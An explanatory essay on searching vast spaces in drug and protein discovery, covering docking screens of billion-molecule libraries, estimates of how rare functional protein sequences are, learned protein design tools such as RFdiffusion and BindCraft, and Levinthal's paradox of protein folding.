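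Even the largest catalogue has only about one molecule for every 2 × 10^20 in the lower estimate. It can still be large enough, because drug researchers need a good molecule, not the best possible one.

### What docking measures

Docking evaluates a molecule by computer before anyone makes it. The program starts from the three-dimensional structure of the target's pocket, tries the molecule there in many positions and shapes, and scores the best fit. The score typically combines close contact between the surfaces, electrical attraction, and the energy needed to pull the molecule out of water.

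*Docking and Scoring in Virtual Screening for Drug Discovery*, by Kitchen, Decornez and colleagues, distinguishes accurately modeling how a molecule sits in a protein's pocket from predicting how active it will be. Docking programs often place the molecule well but estimate binding strength poorly. They usually hold the protein rigid and simplify the surrounding water, because calculating the energies from quantum mechanics would take far too long for billions of molecules. Small errors matter because binding strength depends exponentially on energy. At body temperature, a difference of 1.4 kilocalories per mole changes binding strength tenfold, so an error of 3 kilocalories per mole changes the estimate by a factor of about 130.

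Docking also doesn't show whether the molecule will reach the target in a patient or harm something else on the way. Researchers use it to choose the few dozen or few hundred molecules worth making and testing in an assay.

### Larger libraries, more hits and more errors

In 2019 chemists used a docking program to predict how well 99 million make-on-demand molecules would bind to AmpC, an enzyme that helps bacteria resist penicillin-like antibiotics. The program tried each molecule in about 4,000 orientations and 280 shapes. The chemists picked 51 high-scoring molecules, and the chemical supplier Enamine made 44 of them. Five of the 44 inhibited the enzyme, a hit rate of 11%.

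The same team docked 138 million molecules against the D4 dopamine receptor, a protein in the brain. This time they tested 549 molecules with good, middling and poor scores to see whether the score predicted hits. The hit rate was about 24% among the best-scoring molecules, 12% in the middle of the range, and zero among the worst.

From that curve, they estimated that about 453,000 molecules in the library, or one in 305, bind to the receptor. Random testing would therefore take about 305 assays per hit, while testing the top-scoring molecules took about four. Docking reduced the laboratory work per hit by roughly six bits (six halvings), or between five and seven and a half given the uncertainty in the estimate.

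The number of random tests needed to find a good candidate depends only on the fraction of molecules that are good enough, so having 10^60 possible molecules does not by itself make the search hard. A cipher has one correct key, but the D4 receptor had hundreds of thousands of binders in this library alone, built on more than 72,000 molecular frameworks. Stricter standards lower the fraction. Only about one molecule in 870 would bind ten times as strongly as the threshold for a hit, and far fewer would make usable drugs.

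Larger libraries have produced better hits. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) describes a screen of 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC, followed by assays of 1,521. The hit rate was twice that of the 2019 screen. Hit rates stabilized only after several hundred assays, so the 2019 figure was a rough estimate.

Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, then searched a library of 13.2 billion molecules. They tested 241 molecules against AmpC, and 106 inhibited it at least weakly. They compared 187 of the 241 with the 187 top-scoring molecules tested from the 1.7-billion screen. The larger library yielded 27 inhibitors with a binding constant below 13 micromolar (lower means stronger), compared with 11 from the smaller one.

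*Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* found a similar advantage for a library of 2.6 billion molecules over one of seven million, but the comparison included only 34 assays from the smaller library.

A bigger search also finds more molecules whose scores are badly wrong. Suppose one molecule in 100,000 gets an excellent score without binding, because of a flaw in the scoring. A library of a million contains ten of these, which take up at most a tenth of the top 100, while a library of a billion contains 10,000, enough to fill it. Something similar happened when chemists docked 1.3 billion molecules against the sigma-2 receptor, a protein. Over 98 of the 100 top-ranked molecules owed their scores to misplaced hydrogen atoms.

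Chemists can pick fewer molecules with falsely high scores by spreading their choices over the top million instead of taking the first hundred. In simulations of large libraries, this cut their share of the selection from 100% to between 25% and 50%. It works because falsely high scores are concentrated at the very top of the list, while real binders are spread much more widely.

### Building molecules from pieces

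Mailhot and colleagues estimate that preparing and docking one molecule takes about 30 seconds on one processor core. At that rate, 13.2 billion molecules would take about 12,500 core-years, and the 4.4 trillion molecules in xREAL Space would take over four million.

Each molecule in a make-on-demand catalogue consists of two or three building blocks joined by a known reaction, which makes the catalogue easier to store and search. The file for REAL Space takes up only a few hundred megabytes because it stores the building blocks and the rules for joining them. The drug discovery blog Practical Fragments (2022) describes V-SYNTHES, a search method that uses this structure. Vsevolod Katritch of the University of Southern California and colleagues developed it for an 11-billion-molecule version of REAL Space.

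The program first docks partial molecules. Each contains one building block and the core that the reaction would form, with a small cap in place of the missing building block. The program keeps partial molecules that fit well and have room to grow where the cap is. It then replaces the cap with each compatible building block and docks the results, repeating the step if the molecule has a third building block.

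For example, joining 10,000 acids to 10,000 amines gives 100 million products. Docking each acid with a cap takes 10,000 evaluations, and combining the best 100 acids with every amine takes a million more, so the program evaluates about 1% of the products. This works to the extent that the pieces' contributions roughly add up, as in an NK landscape with a small K. If an acid binds well only with one particular partner, the program will probably discard it before trying that combination.

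V-SYNTHES docked about two million complete molecules out of 11 billion. Katritch's team tested the molecules it selected against cannabinoid receptors, and 33% were hits, compared with 15% from ordinary docking of a 115-million-molecule subset.

### Learning where to look next

In active learning, which does not depend on building blocks, a program docks a random sample, trains a model to predict the scores from the molecules' structures, and uses the model to pick the next batch to dock. The new scores improve the model, and the cycle repeats. *Accelerating high-throughput virtual screening through molecular pool-based active learning* tested this on the 99 million AmpC scores from 2019. After looking up 2.4% of them, the program had found 89.3% of the 50,000 best.

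Luttens, Cabeza de Vaca and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens*, trained a classifier on a million docked molecules and used it to select candidates from 3.5 billion, which reduced the computation needed more than a thousandfold. The gain depends on how well a model can learn to predict the docking scores. In *Docking-score landscapes shape active-learning performance across Vina, Glide, and SILCS*, programs searching the same 1.29 million molecules recovered more of the top scorers when the scores came from the docking program Vina than when they came from Glide, another docking program. Scores that are easier to predict are not necessarily a better guide to binding.

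ChemSTEP, the method that Mailhot and colleagues used, relies on the fact that similar molecules tend to act alike, and it needs no trained model. A 1,024-bit fingerprint records which small groups of atoms each molecule contains. The program docks a random sample, picks up to 100 varied high scorers as "beacons", and docks the molecules whose fingerprints are most similar to them. It then chooses new beacons from the results. Comparing two fingerprints takes less than a millionth of a second, so the program can compare every molecule in the library with every beacon.

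The search can reach molecules very different from its starting molecule through a series of smaller changes. In a test on the sigma-2 receptor, one chain of beacons reached a distance of 0.86 from its starting molecule, on a scale where 0 means identical fingerprints and 1 means no features in common. No step in the chain was longer than 0.52.

The AmpC screen gives enough detail to work out the saving in bits. The target was any molecule above a score that only 50,165 of the 13.2 billion reached, so random selection would take about 263,000 evaluations per success. ChemSTEP found 42,016 of them by selecting 27.5 million molecules, or one per 654. The saving is

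S = log₂(263,000 / 654) ≈ 8.6 bits.

This leaves out the random sample of 132 million molecules that the search began with, which lowers the saving to about six bits when included. Mailhot and colleagues recommend a smaller sample, about 25 million in this case, which would save 7.7 bits if the rest of the search went equally well. AmpC binds almost only negatively charged molecules, so the program automatically gave all others a bad score. A normal screen would have to dock those molecules too.

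The 8.6 bits measure the saving in docking, not in laboratory work. *Evaluating Scalable Supervised Learning for Synthesize-on-Demand Chemical Libraries* provides the figures needed to calculate the saving in laboratory tests. The researchers trained a model on 427,300 compounds already tested against a bacterial target, of which 554, or one in 771, were active. They then used the model to score a billion make-on-demand molecules and tested 68 of the top-scoring ones, and 31 were active. This saves about eight bits on the new tests, but only because the 427,300 earlier tests had already been done.

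### Activity cliffs

Sometimes a tiny change to a molecule destroys its effect, which chemists call an activity cliff. An added group of atoms may hit the wall of the protein pocket where the molecule binds, or the change may remove the one contact that held the molecule in place. Binding strength depends exponentially on binding energy, so losing a single contact can weaken binding a hundredfold.

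Small changes in a molecule's structure can change its effect. One of the D4 molecules strongly activates the receptor and favours one of two signalling pathways in the cell by a factor of 17. A version with the same atoms and bonds, but the opposite arrangement around a single carbon atom, favours the other pathway by a factor of seven. The fingerprints that programs use to compare molecules often ignore such differences in arrangement.

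Cliffs can also cause a screen to miss a whole family of useful molecules. *IspE Inhibitors Identified by a Combination of In Silico and In Vitro* compared docking with a laboratory screen of about 6,000 compounds against a bacterial enzyme. Docking found an active molecule with an aminothiazole core. The laboratory library contained 185 compounds with that core, but none was a hit. Only 17 had the same two positions free as the active molecule, and all 17 carried other groups that probably clashed with the pocket or with a nearby part of the protein.

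The 2019 team measured the effect of relying too heavily on similarity. Docking just one representative of each group of similar molecules would have cut the computing 22-fold. But when they replaced 47 confirmed D4 binders with their groups' representatives, the replacements ranked over a million places lower on average, and only two of the original active frameworks remained. ChemSTEP avoids this error because it uses similarity only to decide what to dock, then scores each molecule separately, but Mailhot and colleagues are unsure how well it would work on families of molecules with many cliffs.

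Docking works best on deep, well-formed pockets, and Mailhot and colleagues expect it to perform poorly on the open surfaces where two proteins meet. In the second CACHE challenge, a public contest to find hits by computer, even leading teams found only weak binders. Slides published by the National Academies list the best compound from one top-five team, which used V-SYNTHES, at 21 micromolar.

### Hit rates of learned and generative methods

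Learned methods can find drug candidates that smaller searches miss. *Identification of potent high-affinity secondary nucleation inhibitors of Aβ42 aggregation* concerns the clumping of a protein fragment linked to Alzheimer's disease. An earlier virtual screen of 1.9 million compounds had found nothing. The researchers used a neural network to guide docking through 539 million compounds and found 19 inhibitors, a hit rate of 54%.

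Generative models propose new molecules instead of choosing from a catalogue. In 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used them to design antibiotics against gonorrhoea and drug-resistant staphylococcus. They made 24 of the designs, and seven killed bacteria selectively. Synthesis partly limited the search, since a model can easily propose molecules that chemists cannot make at a reasonable cost.

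Other models predict binding strength directly from the protein and the molecule. The best known is Boltz-2, which MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025. It came close to the accuracy of detailed physical simulations with about a thousandth of the computation. But in their first search for new molecules, its developers checked the results with simulations, not assays, so they did not measure a hit rate.

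The published hit rates are hard to compare because a hit in one study may bind a hundred times more weakly than a hit in another, and researchers are more likely to publish screens that worked. Variational AI's *100 AI-generated molecules are worth a 1,000,000 molecule high-throughput screen* puts typical hit rates for virtual screening at around 10%, compared with 10% to 40% in a few of the largest screens. The company sells a generative method, so it has an interest in making the alternatives look weak.

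### From a hit to a medicine

After finding a hit, chemists still have to make it stronger, more selective, safer and easier for the body to absorb, and a change that improves one of these properties often worsens another. Variational AI cites a 2010 estimate that finding hits takes about a year and turning one into a candidate for development takes another three and a half years.

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, shows how much time development can still take after a candidate is found. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The company reached a candidate in about 18 months, after synthesising fewer than 80 molecules, and announced it in February 2021. Trials in healthy volunteers followed, then a 12-week trial in 71 patients. Those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity,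 while those on a placebo lost an average of 20, but the trial was too small and short to establish that the drug works.

In September 2026, five and a half years after announcing the candidate, Insilico dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that regulators normally require before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Even an instant search for the molecule would therefore have saved at most 18 months out of about eleven years.

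## How rare are working proteins, and how do learned models find them?

Many newer medicines are proteins, which are much larger than the molecules in a docking library. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that lets it bind other molecules or speed up chemical reactions. Living things build almost all their proteins from 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 can have 20^100, or about 1.3 × 10^130, different sequences. According to *A Strategy for Combinatorial Cavity Design in De Novo Proteins*, one molecule of each would take up more space than the known universe. For a chain of 300, *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* puts the number of possible sequences at 10^390.

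As with drug candidates, the chance that a guess succeeds depends on the fraction of sequences that are good enough. Biologists have measured that fraction in several ways, and *Descent from a common ancestor restricts exploration of protein sequence space* (Isakova, Streltsova and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from one in 10^12 to one in 10^126.

### Four estimates of rarity

The most direct method is to make random proteins and see whether any work. Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak did this in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001), using six trillion random chains of 80 amino acids. They attached each protein to the strand of messenger RNA that encoded it, so they could copy the instructions for any protein that worked. They poured the mixture through a column containing ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Most proteins washed through. Keefe and Szostak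 copied the RNA of those that stuck, made new proteins from it and repeated the process. They ended up with four kinds of ATP-binding protein, unrelated to each other or to any known natural protein. Szostak told ASBMB Today that such proteins were rare, at around one in 10^11 sequences.

*Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem, 2001) describes a weakness in that estimate. Attached RNA seems to have helped the proteins from the first eight rounds bind ATP, so fewer than one in 10^11 may work alone. The researchers obtained proteins that bound ATP tightly by themselves only after further mutation and selection. Keefe and Szostak also applied their figure to any given biological activity. That is a large step from one experiment on binding, because an enzyme must speed up a reaction as well as hold a molecule.

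*Searching sequence space for protein catalysts* (Taylor, 2001) examined chorismate mutase, an enzyme bacteria use to make some of their amino acids. Taylor's team replaced all its helices with partly random ones. They specified only whether each position should be polar (attracted to water) or nonpolar, and the amino acid there was picked at random from four of that type. The team put the resulting genes into bacteria and selected the bacteria that had a working enzyme. The best versions performed much like the natural enzyme, although over 90% of the protein consisted of just eight kinds of amino acid. The work gives an estimate of about one working sequence in 10^24.

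The polar pattern made the experiment feasible. If half of all amino acids were polar, a random chain would match a required pattern at 74 positions, about 80% of this enzyme, only once in 2^74 (about 2 × 10^22) attempts. Taylor's team built the pattern in, so they had to search only sequences that matched it.

Douglas Axe obtained a much smaller fraction in 2004, which advocates of intelligent design have often cited as evidence that proteins could not have evolved. The Panda's Thumb's critique, *Axe (2004) and the evolution of enzyme function* (2007), explains his method. Axe studied a 153-amino-acid section of an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy penicillin. A robust enzyme can tolerate many mutations before it visibly fails, so he first made a weakened version that differed at 22% of positions. He then randomised four clusters of ten amino acids, one cluster at a time, while roughly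 preserving the pattern of polar and nonpolar positions. For two clusters, about three variants in 10,000 still let bacteria grow on a low dose of antibiotic. The rate was one in 100,000 for the third cluster. No variant of the fourth worked, which put its rate below about one in 50,000.

From these results Axe calculated an average tolerance of 0.38 per amino acid, then extended it to the whole section:

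0.38^153 ≈ 10^-64.

Axe estimated that one in 10^77 sequences gives a working protein, after allowing for how often random sequences have a suitable polar pattern and for other folds that might do the same job.

Raising a number to the power of 153 magnifies any error in it. The two most tolerant clusters alone would have given one in 10^54 instead of one in 10^64, and the third alone about one in 3 × 10^76. The main objection on The Panda's Thumb is that the starting enzyme had been weakened, so it was far easier to break than a natural one. Axe chose it because a robust enzyme would have hidden harmful changes, but the experiment doesn't show how much rarer this choice made working proteins look. Tests on one fold also can't show how many unrelated folds would work. At least one other family of enzymes, with a completely different structure, also destroys penicillin-like drugs.

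The table adds an estimate from 1990 for the lambda repressor, a protein that a virus uses to switch genes off.

| Test | Length | Starting point | Estimated frequency | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binds ATP | 80 | Random sequences | 1 in 10^11 | 37 |
| Works as chorismate mutase | 93 | Natural enzyme with partly random helices | 1 in 10^24 | 80 |
| Works as lambda repressor | 92 | Mutated natural protein | 1 in 10^63 | 209 |
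| Destroys penicillin-like drugs | 153 | Weakened natural enzyme | 1 in 10^77 | 256 |

The experiments disagree largely because they count different things. Those that use random libraries count any sequence that passes an easy test, including weak binders that would be useless to a cell, while those that mutate a natural protein count only variations on one solution to a harder task. Even among the mutation experiments, the results for chorismate mutase and the lambda repressor, which are almost the same length, differ by 39 powers of ten, so no single number describes how rare working proteins are.

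How rare working proteins are also depends on how the sequences are chosen. Evolution often creates repetitive sequences by copying short stretches of a gene several times. The American Peptide Society's *Protein Space Illuminated* describes research suggesting that repetitive sequences fold many orders of magnitude more often than fully random ones. The researchers tried seven proteins of one repeating type, and bacteria or other host cells produced all seven.

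### Working sequences have working neighbours

Axe's estimate of one in 10^77 is almost exactly the chance of guessing a 256-bit AES key, yet bacteria have repeatedly adapted their penicillin-destroying enzymes to new antibiotics within years of the drugs' introduction. The bacteria start with an enzyme that already works and change it slightly, whereas an attacker gains nothing by starting with a key that is almost right.

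The biologist John Maynard Smith made the general argument in 1970, as *The New View of Proteins* (Hampton, 2014) recounts. He was replying to Frank Salisbury, who had pointed out a year earlier that a gene for a protein of 300 amino acids has about 10^600 possible sequences, far too many for chance to find a good one. Maynard Smith answered that evolution only has to search near proteins that already exist. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours that differ at one position, and a single change in the DNA can reach about 1,000 of them. If just one of those works at least as well as the original, evolution can move to it and search again from there. Evolution therefore needs only about one in 1,000 of a working protein's reachable neighbours to work as well, however rare working proteins may be elsewhere.

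Maynard Smith compared this to a game of changing one word into another. Ogbunugafor and Hartl (2016), in *A New Take on John Maynard Smith's Concept of Protein Space*, give the example WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE, in which each one-letter change produces another English word. Whether a change works depends on the rest of the word. Replacing O with E turns GONE into GENE, but it turns WORD into WERD, which is not a word. Hampton reports the objection that the game ends at once if it starts with SYZYGY. The comparison therefore assumes that proteins are like WORD rather than SYZYGY, which is what it was meant to show.

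Experiments have since tested that assumption. In a deep mutational scan, researchers make thousands of variants of one protein, sort them by how well they work, and read their DNA to see which changes they carry. In 2016 Karen Sarkisyan and colleagues measured more than 50,000 variants of a jellyfish protein that glows green. Three quarters of single changes dimmed it to some extent, and half of the variants with four changes did not glow at all. Since the other half still glowed, a search that starts from the natural protein can reach many working variants.

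That same year, Nicholas Wu and colleagues tested nearly all 160,000 combinations of amino acids at four positions in a bacterial protein. Many direct routes to the best variants were blocked because two changes that helped together did harm separately. But the protein could often reach those variants by a detour, gaining a change and later losing it. Such detours don't always exist. Hampton describes a failed attempt in the 1970s to adapt an enzyme to a new sugar alcohol through single changes that each improved it.

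### Directed evolution

Directed evolution uses the same kind of local search in the laboratory. Researchers take a protein with at least a trace of the activity they want, make variants, keep the best and repeat. Patsch, Schwander and colleagues (2024) report in *Enriching productive mutational paths accelerates enzyme evolution* that as few as 1% of single changes improve an enzyme, while most of the others are neutral or harmful. Even 1% is ten times the density that Maynard Smith's argument requires.

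Patsch and colleagues started with an enzyme that other researchers had designed on a computer for the Kemp elimination, a simple test reaction that removes a proton from a carbon atom. The enzyme has 5,757 possible single changes. In each round, the team used software to discard most of the changes that would probably make the protein less stable, screened about 1,800 of the rest, and then tested combinations of the best. After five rounds and roughly 10,000 screened variants, the enzyme had 16 changes and was more than 200 times as efficient. About 5 × 10^46 sequences differ from the original at exactly 16 positions.

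An earlier team had spent 17 rounds improving the same enzyme and reached about the same efficiency. The two final versions shared only one change, so there must be many good solutions. But when Patsch and colleagues combined the changes from both, the resulting enzymes were 35 to 55 times less efficient than either. Efficiency rises smoothly near each solution, but the sequences between solutions are poor, which is why directed evolution works from a promising start but can't find the best protein overall.

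It also can't start from a protein with no measurable activity, because researchers then can't tell which variants are closer to being active. Without that information, the search resembles looking for a key.

### How much has evolution already searched?

Design models learn mostly from natural proteins, so it matters how much of the space those proteins cover. Isakova and colleagues compared related sequences from bacteria and vertebrates with simulations of how they might have evolved. They found that natural sequences occupy a tiny part of the region that would probably work, mainly because each family started from one ancestor and has not had time to spread out. For DnaA, a bacterial protein, they estimated that the whole region is up to 10^36 times as large as the part that one group of bacteria occupies. This is a deliberate overestimate, because it assumes that a protein tolerates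 the same share of changes everywhere, when that share actually falls with distance from natural sequences.

*How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life* takes nearly the opposite view and dismisses 20^100 as a straw man. It argues that many amino acids are interchangeable, so life could have tried every version that differs in a way that matters. If only the pattern of polar and nonpolar amino acids mattered, a chain of 100 amino acids would have 2^100, or about 10^30, versions. Taylor's enzyme, made almost entirely from eight kinds of amino acid, lends this some support. But the experiment also showed that certain positions in the active site, where the reaction happens, need particular amino acids, so the polar pattern alone cannot be enough for an enzyme.

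The two positions are easier to reconcile if life has tried most general types of protein but few of the sequences that could produce each type. *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* is consistent with this, since it reports routes through working sequences between related proteins whose own sequences have little in common.

### How learned models design a protein

Learned models can propose a new protein without starting from a natural one. The usual test is to design a binder, a small protein that sticks to a chosen spot on another protein. A binder might, for instance, stop a virus from entering a cell. One widely used method combines two programs from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington.

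The first program, RFdiffusion, generates a backbone, the path of the chain through space, before its amino acids are chosen. It was trained to restore known protein structures after random noise had been added to them. To design a binder, it places a random cloud of points next to the target and removes the apparent noise in small steps until the points form a plausible chain that fits against the target.

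ProteinMPNN then generates a sequence for that backbone one amino acid at a time, based on the surrounding shape and the amino acids already placed. Designers usually generate several sequences per backbone, because many sequences can fold into the same shape.

Designers next use AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, to check whether each design is likely to fold as intended and sit against the target in the right place. They throw out most of the candidates. They then order DNA for the rest, use bacteria or yeast to make the proteins, and measure whether they bind to the target.

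The method avoids searching 20^100 sequences by choosing the shape first and then filling in amino acids that suit it. The filter is much cheaper than a laboratory test, so designers can discard thousands of candidates. It can still pass proteins that don't work, since AlphaFold's prediction may be wrong or the protein may clump together in solution.

When Baker's laboratory presented RFdiffusion in 2023, it tested fewer than 100 designs against each of five targets, and 19% of the designs bound. The laboratory's previous method, which relied on physical energy calculations, succeeded about one-hundredth as often.

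BindCraft, which another group published in 2025, uses AlphaFold to create designs as well as check them. The program starts with a random sequence and has AlphaFold predict how it would fold and bind. It then calculates how changing each amino acid would affect the prediction, adjusts the sequence to improve it, and repeats. The program can therefore use a nearly correct sequence to work out which changes would bring it closer to a correct one. The share of designs that worked ranged from 10% to 100% across 12 targets and averaged about 46%.

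Success rates like these can be converted into a saving in bits. At 19%, a designer needs 5.3 laboratory tests per binder on average. If random sequences bound the target as often as Keefe and Szostak's bound ATP, guessing would take 10^11 tests. The saving is then

S = log₂(10^11 / 5.3) ≈ 34 bits.

BindCraft's average saves about 35 bits, and a perfect method would save 37, because every success takes at least one test. The baseline is uncertain, since a chosen spot on a protein may be harder to bind than ATP. The Panda's Thumb gives one in 10^15 as the low end for random libraries, which would raise the saving for RFdiffusion to 47 bits. Neither figure includes the designs that the filter rejected, or the roughly 200,000 protein structures that laboratories worked out over five decades and that made the training possible.

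### Antibodies and enzymes

Antibodies are harder to design than other binders because they bind their targets with flexible loops, whose shapes are difficult to predict. When Baker's laboratory adapted RFdiffusion to antibodies, it often had to screen thousands of designs to find a few that bound, usually weakly. In 2025, Chai Discovery tested its model Chai-2 on 52 targets, with at most 20 designs for each. About 16% of the designs bound, and half of the targets had at least one design that bound. An antibody drug must also be stable, easy to manufacture and unlikely to provoke an immune reaction, and binding tests don't measure these properties.

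Enzymes are even harder to design than binders, because a binder has to hold its target, while an enzyme has to hold a molecule throughout a reaction that may take several steps. A structural error smaller than the width of an atom can stop the reaction. AlphaFold's confidence score for a structure gives little indication of how fast the enzyme will work, so designers lack a filter as useful as the one they have for binders.

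They have nevertheless made rapid progress. Biochemists measure an enzyme's efficiency by how readily it converts the molecules it meets, in M⁻¹s⁻¹ (per molar per second). The enzyme that Patsch and colleagues evolved reached 1.7 × 10^5. In 2025 Sarel Fleishman's group at the Weizmann Institute designed an enzyme for the same reaction that exceeded 10^5 without laboratory evolution. Baker's laboratory reached 2.2 × 10^5 that year with designed enzymes that split esters, a reaction with more steps. These values are typical of natural enzymes, but the fastest reach 10^8 or more. Both groups also used test molecules that react unusually easily, and many reactions that industry wants to speed up involve much stronger bonds.

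A model can learn from any protein how chains fold and how surfaces fit together, which is enough to design many binders that resemble nothing in nature. But it can't learn the chemistry of a reaction that has few natural examples this way. Isakova and colleagues report that even models trained for one function predict poorly when a sequence differs from known ones at many positions. In OIST's *Identifying the limits of protein evolution*, Fyodor Kondrashov, who led the study, asks how anyone can be confident that models trained on known proteins will produce truly diverse designs. The team suggests making and testing sequences far from any natural protein, so that models can learn from those too.

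## Why do proteins fold in seconds when they have so many possible shapes?

Most proteins must fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, the native structure, before they can work. Many small proteins fold unaided. When chemists unfold one in a test tube and then restore normal conditions, it returns to its native structure, often within seconds. Yet almost every amino acid in the chain has two bonds that can rotate, so a single protein has an enormous number of possible shapes.

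Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, considered a chain of 150 amino acids that can rotate at 300 bonds. If each bond has about ten positions, the chain has 10^300 possible shapes, but a protein that folds in a few seconds has time to try at most about 10^8. Levinthal concluded that short stretches of the chain quickly form stable local contacts that guide the rest of the folding, so proteins don't search at random. The puzzle became known as Levinthal's paradox, although Levinthal presented it together with this answer.

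The usual version of the paradox uses smaller numbers. *Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) describes a chain of 101 amino acids in which each of the 100 connecting bonds has three possible states, giving 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, shapes. Trying them all at 10^13 shapes a second would take about 1.6 × 10^27 years. A chain that folds in one second at that rate passes through only 10^13 shapes, which is 115 fewer bits of search than random guessing.

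### A small bias towards the right shape

Zwanzig and colleagues showed that a slight preference for the correct state at each bond is enough to remove the paradox. In their model, a bond is correct if it has the same state as in the native structure. Incorrect bonds become correct at a rate k₁, and correct bonds become incorrect at a rate k₀, whatever the other bonds are doing. Each bond has ν incorrect states, whose energy is higher than that of the correct state by an amount U. The ratio of the two rates is

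K = k₀/k₁ = ν · e^(−U/kT),

where kT is the typical energy of thermal motion. For a chain of N bonds, the average time until all of them are correct at once is approximately

t ≈ (1 + K)^N / (N · k₀).

With two incorrect states and no energy penalty, K is 2 and the numerator is the full 3^100. With a penalty of 2kT, or about 1.2 kilocalories per mole at body temperature, K falls to 0.27. If k₁ is a billion per second, then k₀ is 2.7 × 10^8 per second and the average time is 1.27^100 / (2.7 × 10^10), or about one second. The table gives the results for other penalties.

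| Energy penalty for an incorrect bond | K | Average time to fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 × 10^28 years |
| kT | 0.74 | 390,000 years |
| 2kT | 0.27 | 1 second |
| 3kT | 0.10 | 1.5 microseconds |

The energy is much like a test that returns the number of correct bits in a key, because each bond contributes to it separately. But heat keeps undoing correct bonds. With a penalty of 2kT per incorrect bond, only about 79 of the 100 bonds are correct at a typical moment, and a fully correct chain lasts about 40 trillionths of a second before a bond changes. The model therefore explains how a chain could find its native structure quickly, but not why it stays there. Staying there also depends on contacts between distant parts of the chain, which the model leaves out. The model also assumes that each bond's correct state has the lowest energy, which need not be true for an arbitrary sequence.

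### Funnels and frustration

Physicists picture folding as movement across an energy landscape, in which a shape's height is its energy. In *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding*, Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues compare the landscape implied by Levinthal's calculation to a flat golf course with one hole, which a ball rolling at random would almost never find. If the landscape is shaped like a funnel instead, the energy tends to fall as the chain comes to resemble its native structure, so thermal motion carries the chain to that structure from almost any starting shape.

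A landscape has this form only if the attractions within the chain mostly favour the same shape. Amino acids that avoid water, for instance, tend to cluster together, but when two of them meet, so do their neighbours along the chain, which may be a poor match. A chain is frustrated when no shape can satisfy all its interactions at once.

Bryngelson and colleagues illustrate this with a model chain of 27 beads on a cubic grid. The beads come in two kinds, and touching beads attract each other strongly if they are the same kind and weakly if they are not. The most compact shapes are cubes with 28 contacts. One sequence of beads can fold into a cube in which all 28 contacts are strong, and most shapes with slightly higher energy share 18 to 26 of those contacts. The best shape for another sequence has only 24 strong contacts and four weak ones, and some shapes with almost the same energy share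 only four to 12 contacts with it.

In simulations, the unfrustrated sequence folds well. The frustrated one gets stuck in shapes that are almost as stable as the best one but very different from it, and it has to rearrange completely before another attempt at folding. Energy is therefore a poor guide to how close the frustrated sequence is to its most stable shape, although it is a good guide for the unfrustrated one.

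Most random sequences are frustrated. Bryngelson and Wolynes proposed that natural proteins, unlike them, are minimally frustrated because natural selection has favoured sequences that fold reliably. Experiments with random and newly designed sequences support this, since most of those chains settled into several shapes instead of one. Levinthal had already suggested in the 1969 talk that a random chain of 150 amino acids would probably not need to have a unique fold. Natural proteins still have some frustration, because selection only has to make them fold well enough.

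### Crossing the barrier

Ivankov and Finkelstein argue in *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times* (2020) that a funnel alone doesn't explain fast folding. Proteins also fold when the folded and unfolded states are equally stable, so nothing drives the chain towards the native structure overall. The folded state has lower energy, but the unfolded state's far greater number of possible shapes cancels out that advantage. On a golf-course landscape, the chain would have to lose all its freedom of movement before its energy fell at all, which would take an astronomically long time.

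Their solution is that folding spreads from a small region, much as a crystal grows from a seed. Each amino acid that joins the folded region loses its freedom but immediately gains attractions to its new neighbours. Only those at the region's surface are missing some of their attractions, so the barrier grows with the surface area, or as L^(2/3) for a chain of L amino acids. The folding time is roughly

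t ≈ τ · exp[(1 ± 0.5) · L^(2/3)],

where τ is the time an amino acid takes to join, at most about 10 nanoseconds. The range allows for simpler and more tangled native structures. For 100 amino acids, the formula gives between half a millisecond and 13 days. Under normal conditions, where the folded state is more stable, folding can be up to 100,000 times faster. Measured times for 107 proteins fit the predicted range, although the formula predicts individual times only roughly.

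This time still grows steeply with length, so the argument works only for fairly short chains. Ivankov and Finkelstein note that compact units of more than about 500 amino acids do not seem to occur in nature. Longer proteins consist of several such units, called domains, that fold more or less independently.

### Why folding can be both NP-hard and fast

Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in a drastically simplified model. The model treats a protein as a chain of water-avoiding and neutral units laid out on a grid. Its lowest-energy fold is the one with the most pairs of water-avoiding units that touch without being next to each other in the chain. *On the Complexity of Protein Folding*, by Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues, proved that finding this fold is NP-hard on a square grid. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton had proved the same for a cubic grid a few months earlier.

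The proof by Crescenzi and colleagues converts another hard problem, deciding whether a network has a route that visits every point exactly once, into a folding problem. Long stretches of the chain represent the points, and they fit together best as parallel strips. Two adjacent strips match better if their points are linked. The chain can reach a certain score only if the strips can follow the order of such a route, so a fast way to fold every chain would also quickly show whether any given network has one.

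The NP-hardness proof is compatible with fast folding in nature because NP-hardness concerns the worst case and how difficulty grows with chain length. The chains in the proof are also very different from proteins. For a network of ten points, the construction needs more than 10^16 strips, while a typical protein has a few hundred amino acids. Much shorter chains may be hard to fold too, but natural selection would tend to eliminate proteins that folded too slowly. *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction* proves NP-hardness for more general energy formulas and concludes that an efficient prediction method would have to exploit properties specific to proteins.

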